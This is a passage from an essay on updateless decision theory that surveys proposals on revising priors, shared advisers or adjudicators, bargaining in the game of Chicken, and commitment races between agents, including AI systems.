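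Another commenter proposed that an agent be updateless about observations but update on the results of calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It gives up the expected gain when Omega uses a digit of π, but the commenter doubted that such cases are common. Soto questioned whether we can separate calculation from observation so neatly, and whether other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they had thought things through. The second doubt is more troubling, because an agent that always thinks first may find that its opponent has already named 9.

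Nesov disagreed that there is a simple trade-off between updating and not updating. An agent can know something without using it to choose its policy, then use it as soon as it applies the policy. In Drescher's problem, the agent could decide what to do if the box is full and what to do if it is empty before looking at its simulation of the predictor. The problem then becomes Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which UDT can handle. The delay keeps the agent's reasoning simple enough for others to follow. This is a good answer when the agent knows which facts to leave until later, but a bad prior could also mislead it about which facts those are.

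### Revising a bad prior

A prior can be bad because it leaves something out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent called Alice who is playing Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Her opponent is a predictor who moves first. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she keeps going, −1 if she swerves after the predictor keeps going, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to keep going whatever happens. A crazy one never swerves. If p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, her two main policies are worth:

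- Always keep going: −10p
- Swerve if the predictor keeps going: −1

She should be willing to swerve only if p is above one in ten.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she adopts the policy of never swerving. Then she sees the predictor coming straight at her, and the possibility occurs to her. A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to the original policy, whereas an open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start, had it known of this possibility, and switches to the policy that this prior favours. If Alice decides that p should have been one half, she swerves.

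Alice is still updateless, though. If she decides that p should have been one in twenty, the policy of always keeping going is worth −0.5, so she keeps going even now. An updateful agent would swerve in either case to avoid the crash. Alice has changed her list of possibilities, but she still doesn't count the oncoming car as evidence about which of them is true.

A normal predictor who understands Alice can exploit her open-mindedness by deliberately keeping going, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior recommends. They would rather follow the revised prior, but they accept that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for example because others would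 find a fixed policy easier to predict.

A prior can also be bad because of what it includes. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives the example of a prior that assigns a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World, where the lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere else. A UDT agent with this prior will refuse Omega's offer on Earth, even after it has clear evidence that it is there. An agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds that could influence its behaviour in the same way.

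In Demski's other example, the mugging never ends. Omega asks for another $100 every week, always on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. If money keeps its value to the agent, UDT pays forever. Many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

To avoid this, Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent applies UDT with a prior updated on its first f(t) observations, where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. The agent eventually updates on every fact, including the coin's outcome, and stops paying. Demski hopes that with a slow enough f, the agent would still pay in muggings that use a new coin each time. In a similar proposal by Soto, a small reasoner recommends policies to a large one, and both learn, but the small one learns much more slowly.

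An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that any such agent would want to turn itself into a fully updateless one. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents want to stay as they are. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* have since made some progress towards proving this, but they cover only whether the agent approves of itself by the standards of its own prior. Demski's deeper reply is that we may be uncertain which prior is the right one. Suppose we build an AI to use the human prior, and have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which is correct and then use it, without giving permanent weight to the other.

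It might also help to let the possible worlds bargain. Demski gives a toy example in which someone has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, each time on the basis of the same coin. Instead of maximising expected money, the person maximises the product of what they would have on heads and on tails:

| Times they pay | Money on heads | Money on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
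| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

They should pay twice and then stop, assuming both sides would be left with nothing if they failed to agree. If each side would keep its $500 instead, the tails side would gain nothing by paying, and they would not reach a bargain, as happened under the rule in *Geometric UDT*.

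A reader of Soto's argument suggested that an updateless agent could keep improving its policy as it thinks, and always act on the best one found so far. Since it can consider updateful policies too, it should do at least as well as an updateful agent. This would help an agent that chose a poor policy because it hadn't had time to think. But if it keeps judging policies by a prior that gives Lizard World significant weight, more thinking will only make it better at pleasing the lizards. And once it has calculated the digit of π, paying Omega will no longer look like the best policy, unless some rule excludes that result from the comparison.

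## A shared adviser that separate agents agree to follow

An agent with limited computing power may have to let a simpler reasoner choose its policy. If a second agent can consult the same reasoner, the two can coordinate even though neither is a copy of the other. Vladimir Nesov calls such a shared reasoner an adjudicator and regards it as an agent in its own right. When two agents follow an adjudicator, there are therefore three agents, two that act and one that chooses for both.

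### How an adjudicator works

Suppose that P and Q want to coordinate but can't communicate. The usual suggestion is that they model each other, but then P's model of Q has to include Q's model of P, which includes P's model of Q, and so on. If P and Q are about equally complex, neither can simulate the other from start to finish.

Nesov's solution is for both of them to think about something simpler, which he calls R:

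1. P and Q have some common knowledge about each other, meaning things that both know, that both know the other knows, and so on.
2. This common knowledge is enough to specify an algorithm, R, that can make decisions.
3. P and Q each run R, so R has an instance in both of their minds.
4. Each of them gives R some influence over what it does.
5. If the amount of influence is also common knowledge, R knows it too.
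6. R decides what to recommend, taking into account how far P and Q will follow it.

R has to reason roughly as FDT recommends, because P's and Q's actions don't affect each other and have only R's algorithm in common. Nesov thinks R does the coordinating, and P and Q only allow it to.

Soares's shared decision procedure was already part of each person, so coordination depended on two people happening to have it in common. Similarly, an older suggestion on LessWrong was that two players in a prisoner's dilemma, P and Q, could cooperate by proving that their decision algorithms were both equivalent to some third algorithm. This is a demanding requirement, since P's algorithm may contain things that Q knows nothing about. A shared adviser, R, doesn't have to be equivalent to either player's algorithm, and P and Q can know R perfectly without knowing each other, or even themselves, in detail.

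Counterfactual mugging fits this description if we treat the person on tails as P and the person on heads as Q. Their common knowledge can include everything except how the coin landed, so R doesn't know that. If R wants as much money as possible on average, it tells the person on tails to pay. But common knowledge alone doesn't give R this goal, because P and Q might know exactly what each of them wants and still have no agreed way to weigh one's gains against the other's losses.

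Nesov uses the word contract for any computation whose results several agents have agreed to follow. "Drive on the left" is a contract in this sense, though a very simple one that takes no account of who is driving or why. An adjudicator is a contract that is also an agent. It knows something about the surroundings of the agents it serves, and can use this knowledge to choose what to tell them. Agents can have many contracts with one another, and Nesov thinks that the typical way to coordinate without communicating is just to follow shared ideas. Someone who votes because people like them ought to vote doesn't need to simulate the other voters. (Voting isn't a pure example, as a commenter noted, because turnout is published and can affect who votes next time.)

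Nesov even counts an agent's knowledge of the world as a contract between the agent and the world, so two agents acting in one world are three parties coordinating. He describes an updateless agent as an abstract computation that nobody can run in full, and the flawed instances of it around us as what the world "knows" about it. Unlike P and Q, though, a world can't decide whether to accept a contract. The comparison may help explain how an abstract agent could have any influence through limited instances, but it doesn't give P a reason to do what R recommends.

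### Agreeing before the answer is known

Nesov thinks that agents P and Q should decide whether to adopt a contract before they see its result, and shouldn't reconsider afterwards. Suppose that two strangers play the psychological twins' prisoner's dilemma, and both run a shared adviser, R, which recommends cooperating. If each player then considers whether to take this advice, each finds that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. R therefore has no real influence over either player, and it can compute this in advance.

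Committing early also makes it easier to reason about what R might do. Before anyone has run R, P and Q can ask what would follow from each possible result without supposing anything they know to be false.

Nesov adds that a contract whose result nobody has computed should prevent commitment races, in which each agent tries to bind itself before the others do. If P doesn't yet know whether R will favour P or Q, it has less reason to commit to a demand before Q does.

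These advantages are hard to combine with R's simplicity, and R has to be simple enough for P and Q to run. The simpler R is, the easier its advice is to predict. The person on tails can see at once that R's advice will be to hand over $100. If they haven't already committed to R, then they, like the strangers who have read its advice, will want a reason to follow it.

### Following someone you both trust

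The AI researcher Richard Ngo arrived at a similar idea by asking whether UDT is really about time. He imagined two agents, A and B, in a situation much messier than a prisoner's dilemma. Both must take long sequences of actions, and each has many opportunities to gain a subtle advantage at the other's expense. An agreement like "if you do X, I'll do Y" can cover only the opportunities they think of beforehand.

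Ngo suggested that A and B instead agree that each will follow the advice of a person Z if the other does. Z should be someone they both trust to be moral, neutral and competent. If a new way to cheat turns up later, Z will advise against it. Z needn't be available to answer questions, because A and B can work out for themselves what Z would say.

If A and B can barely communicate, they also have to choose the same adviser Z. Ngo thought they should look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion. Two followers of the same religion might both ask what its central figure would advise, even if somebody else would give better advice. People of different religions could try to follow the compromise their two central figures would have reached.

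UDT is the special case in which A and B choose Z by the rule "keep forgetting information until you don't know if you're A or B". If A is a person after a coin lands tails and B is the same person after it lands heads, forgetting the result takes both back to that person before the toss. If A and B are strangers with no shared past, they may be able to forget things in several orders, leading to different advisers. Ngo suggested that they could try all the orders and follow the combined advice of the resulting council of advisers.

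On this account, an ex ante standpoint is useful because both later selves can work out the earlier self's opinion, and because that opinion doesn't favor either of them. But they won't necessarily both want to consult it. In the smaller-stakes mugging, someone who didn't know whether they were Bob or Clare would want the deal, so Z would tell Clare to pay. But Clare has always known that she is Clare, and has no reason to accept "I'll follow Z if you do" from Bob. Ngo's agreement explains why A and B would defer to Z when both expect to gain. If only one of them does, the other needs a separate reason to ignore which person they are.

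A reply to Ngo pointed out that people usually imagine Z as similar to A and B, with a policy that is fully transparent to both. It described a Z that could be much smaller than either, unlike them, and easier to understand. Such a Z could still be an agent, and might in time become more capable than A and B were when they first thought of it. A and B would then be committing to deal with Z in future without knowing everything it would become.

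One instance of Z would grow up near A and another near B. If each learned only from its own surroundings, they would soon become two advisers who gave conflicting advice. To prevent this, they would need to keep a common core with enough information about both instances to plan for each. Dai's two copies have the same problem. A growing adviser could handle situations that A and B never thought of, but A and B would find it harder to know what they were agreeing to.

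### An adviser for Chicken

The game of Chicken shows how an adviser can help agents who want different things. The two drivers are P and Q, and each pair of numbers below gives P's payoff first.

| | Q goes straight | Q swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **P goes straight** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **P swerves** | 1, 5 | 2, 2 |

Each player wants to go straight while the other swerves. If they play repeatedly, an adviser could have them take turns. If they play only once, it could use a calculation that works like a coin toss, such as whether some distant digit of π is odd. Either way, each player gets 5 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 3.

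They can't do this well by tossing separate coins. If each swerves with probability p, each expects to get

2p² + 5p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 6p − 4p².

This is at most 2.25, which they get if each swerves three-quarters of the time. Even that isn't stable, because a player who expects the other to swerve so often would rather go straight.

| How they choose | Average for each player |
|---|---|
| Separate coins, at the only odds from which neither wants to depart | 1.25 |
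| Both always swerve | 2 |
| Separate coins, at the best odds | 2.25 |
| The adviser's coin | 3 |

Once both players have adopted this adviser, each has a selfish reason to obey it. A player told to swerve knows that the other has been told to go straight, so disobeying would cause a crash and reduce their payoff from 1 to 0. A player told to go straight would lower their payoff to 2 by swerving. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player can gain by ignoring advice to cooperate.

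Choosing an adviser without knowing whether you are P or Q doesn't quite single out this one. An adviser that always tells P to go straight and Q to swerve would also give you an expected average of 3. But Q, who knows they are Q, expects only 1 from it. To keep Q following its advice, an adviser has to consider how the total is divided as well as how large it is.

It also matters that the adviser knows how much influence it has. Suppose Q always obeys when told to go straight, but only 80% of the time when told to swerve. Telling P to go straight and Q to swerve now gives them averages of 4 and 0.8, while telling P to swerve and Q to go straight still gives them 1 and 5. An adviser that wants the largest total will always choose the second, so Q's stubbornness raises its payoff from 3 to 5. An adviser that wants equal payoffs will send P straight about 56% of the time. Both players then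 average 2.67, which is less than the 3 Q would get by always obeying. Whether Q gains by resisting depends on what the adviser is trying to achieve.

### When one player has already committed

Suppose P has already committed to going straight, and Q learns this before choosing. The adviser can then affect only what Q does.

| What Q does | P's average | Q's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 5 | 1 |
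| Keeps following the adviser's coin | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Goes straight 40% of the time | 3 | 0.6 |

Once P has committed, swerving is Q's best response. But if P can predict that Q will swerve, P earns 5 by committing and only 3 by accepting the adviser. If Q's policy is to go straight more than 40% of the time against a committed player, P does better by accepting the adviser. The policy lowers Q's payoff only if P commits anyway.

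A LessWrong contributor wrote a program that generalizes this idea. It first tries to agree with the other player's program on the joint policy that is best for both. If the programs disagree about what is best, it limits the other player to slightly less than they would have received under the outcome it considers good. Within that limit, it does as well as it can for its own side. In Chicken, Q's program might hold P to 2.75 by going straight 45% of the time, which would give P a reason to accept Q's idea of a good outcome.

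Soto asked why Q should go straight after learning that P certainly will. He thought the reason would probably be that Q cared about fairness, or about what might have happened instead. He also saw no guarantee that Q's firmness would persuade P in advance, since P might have decided to punish anyone whose idea of fairness was too far from P's own. Soto shared the intuition that completely giving in isn't always best in realistic situations, but he argued that how well resistance works depends on what each player believes about the other beforehand.

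Resistance also doesn't deter a player who would go straight whatever Q's policy was. Against such a player, resisting gets Q 0.55 instead of 1.

### How two updateless agents choose an equilibrium

UDT looks strong in Chicken when only one player uses it. It can choose a policy of going straight, and an updateful opponent who learns of this will swerve. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, asked what happens when both players use it. Each would like to settle its policy first and make the other respond, but neither can see what the other has chosen. He compared this to two people writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate, since both get 0 if both write "straight".

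Chicken has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, and each player prefers a different one. Game theorists often explain how players reach an equilibrium by supposing that they play many times, in reality or in imagination, and learn what to expect. Demski thought that UDT agents would need something like this, which means they would have to update on what they learned about each other. But when patient players play repeatedly, they can sustain a very wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who departs from the agreed pattern, a result called the folk theorem. In Chicken, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by always swerving, so an average of 1.1 each can be as stable as an average of 3 each, and learning might lead to either.

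The best-known model of cooperation between programs may depend on hidden learning too. FairBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Demski observed that we calculate what such programs do in a series of rounds, and a statement counts as provable in a given round if it has been true in every earlier one. FairBot then looks like a player who cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Demski offered this only as an intuition and said it was far from a proof that agents have to learn.

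A UDT agent tries to choose first, which makes matters worse. In Chicken, an agent has two options if it chooses an action, four if it chooses a response to each of its opponent's actions, and 16 if it chooses a response to each of those four policies. One level further up, it has 65,536. But an agent that wants others to respond to its policy has to choose quickly and simply enough for them to predict. It therefore has, as Demski put it, "to make a more complicated decision via less-capable means".

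He also doubted that different agents could coordinate by imagining that they don't know who they are, which philosophers call stepping behind a veil of ignorance. One agent can do this because all its later selves started from the same prior. Two people's beliefs mostly agree because they have learned about the same world, and if they set aside what they have learned, they may set aside the reasons they agree. This is a serious difficulty for Ngo's rule about forgetting, because forgetting might lead A and B to different advisers. A council of advisers would help only if A and B had already agreed on who sits on it and how to combine the advice. Demski thought that carefully designed veils, based on what agents have learned, would be more likely to match.

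One commenter on Demski's essay thought that an updateless agent had less to fear, because it could crash into anyone who chose to be reckless to exploit it. The commenter proposed a program that picks the action with the highest payoff it can prove it will get. In Chicken, this program swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will. Another commenter asked what would happen if a human played against a copy of the program with vastly more computing power. The human could reason that the program would simulate them, prove that they were going straight, and swerve. The first commenter agreed that the human could safely go straight. To keep from losing this way, the program would have to avoid treating its proof about the human as settled, and nobody knows how to make an agent do this in general.

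cousin_it concluded that no player is best at every game with several players, because the best player depends on who else is there. Chicken illustrates this, since the best reply to someone who always swerves is the worst reply to someone who always goes straight. Demski agreed, but wasn't looking for a strategy that beats everyone. A person facing an uncertain world can still choose what is best given their uncertainty, and he wanted a way to think about other agents that was equally satisfying.

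### Races to commit

Two months after Demski's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) described the wider danger. It considered agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it without knowing the other has, they crash.

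"First" refers to the order in which each agent learns about others and makes commitments, not to clock time. What matters is which commitments an agent has learned about when it makes a choice. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it early, but it also has a reason to think longer and avoid a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo worries that the incentive to act early will push agents to commit before they have thought enough, even though all of them would be better off if everyone waited.

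Agents can get into this trouble without intending to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree slightly about which demands are fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, the largest-product rule from *Geometric UDT*. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

These can conflict. For example, P and Q have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree, but Q has no use for more than $50.

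| | P receives | Q receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $50 | $50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $66.67 | $33.33 |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each agent gets two-thirds of its maximum. If P has committed to this solution and Q to Nash's, P insists on $66.67 and Q on $50, for a total of $116.67. Each thinks it is asking only for its fair share and that the other is bullying it.

Kokotajlo didn't claim that such disasters were likely to be the normal result, and he wasn't certain that the problem was big. But he remembered resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how AI systems that can make credible commitments could cooperate if others had committed to cooperate in the same way, but could also lock in demands that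 can't all be met.

Some proposed remedies try to slow the race. In one, every commitment stays provisional for a fixed period, after which each agent confirms or withdraws its own. An agent can make that choice depend on what others have already decided. P and Q would have a chance to notice the $116.67 before they were stuck with it. But the delay protects only agents who have adopted the protocol, and it can set off new races over how to use the waiting period.

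*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid being influenced by the other side by not simulating it until the ASI had committed. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. The author now claims only that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from causing a disaster. That might keep P and Q from fighting over $16.67, but it wouldn't stop them from racing.

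### Choosing the same adviser

Ngo thought that UDT leads to commitment races because it has each agent commit separately and as early as possible. He suggested that A and B make only symmetric commitments, such as "I'll follow Z if you do". One commenter replied that this assumes the problem is already solved, because agents could race over whether to make only symmetric commitments.

The payoffs in Chicken show why. Suppose each player either adopts the fair adviser or commits to going straight, and a player who adopts the adviser swerves if the other has committed to going straight.

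| | Q adopts the adviser | Q commits to going straight |
|---|---|---|
| **P adopts the adviser** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **P commits to going straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with 3 in place of 2. The adviser has made cooperation more attractive, but each player still does best by committing while the other cooperates.

An adviser that resists committed players can change this. If it has its followers go straight 45% of the time against a committed player, the committed player gets 2.75 and the follower gets 0.55. Adopting the adviser is then better than committing whatever the other player does, since it yields 3 rather than 2.75 if the other player also adopts it, and 0.55 rather than 0 if the other player commits. This works only if P knows about the adviser before committing and Q keeps following it even when swerving would get Q more.

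Suppose P proposes a different adviser, one that sends P straight two-thirds of the time and Q straight the other third. This adviser is worth 3.67 to P and 2.33 to Q, so Q prefers the fair one. If each follows the adviser they prefer and the two advisers' coins are unrelated, P averages 2.17 and Q averages 1.5. Both would do better by sharing either adviser. Their position is much like that of the copies in Dai's harder game, who each preferred a different split.

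To choose an adviser, P also needs some idea of whether Q would choose the same one. Soto argues that even very capable agents might keep disagreeing about such questions. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. From what she knows of programs like his, she predicts that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob predicts that he would have responded well, and is surprised that she didn't commit. They fail to cooperate, and neither learns whose prediction was right, because Alice never made the commitment. Two agents can agree about every mathematical fact they have checked and still guess differently about what would have happened in cases that never arise.

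They could make the commitment occasionally to see what happens, but this might upset arrangements that were working. As another possibility, Soto suggested that both agents could imagine repeating, as a single reasoner, everything they had learned about mathematics. This joint reasoner might be an obvious enough choice for both to settle on, and would serve much the same purpose as Nesov's R. But each agent would still have to predict whether the other would consult it.

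The commenter who objected to Ngo's symmetric commitments also thought that Nesov's contracts couldn't solve miscoordination in general. At best, the commenter thought, they might be a practical way for agents who were already fairly nice to start coordinating. Nesov replied that contracts describe what coordination looks like once agents have established it, and that an adjudicator can then keep its instances coordinated. He agreed that the central question is how agents should establish coordination, and thought that a theory of coordination should tell them how to construct their contracts.

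Nesov denied that any of this depends on niceness. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, comes to reflect patterns in the world through training, whether or not the world is nice. He regards this as coordination established through learning, and thinks decision theorists pay too much attention to agents controlling outcomes. But the network gets corrected whenever it predicts its training data badly, and the data isn't an agent that could gain by committing first. P and Q, by contrast, may meet only once, and each may gain by making the other adapt.
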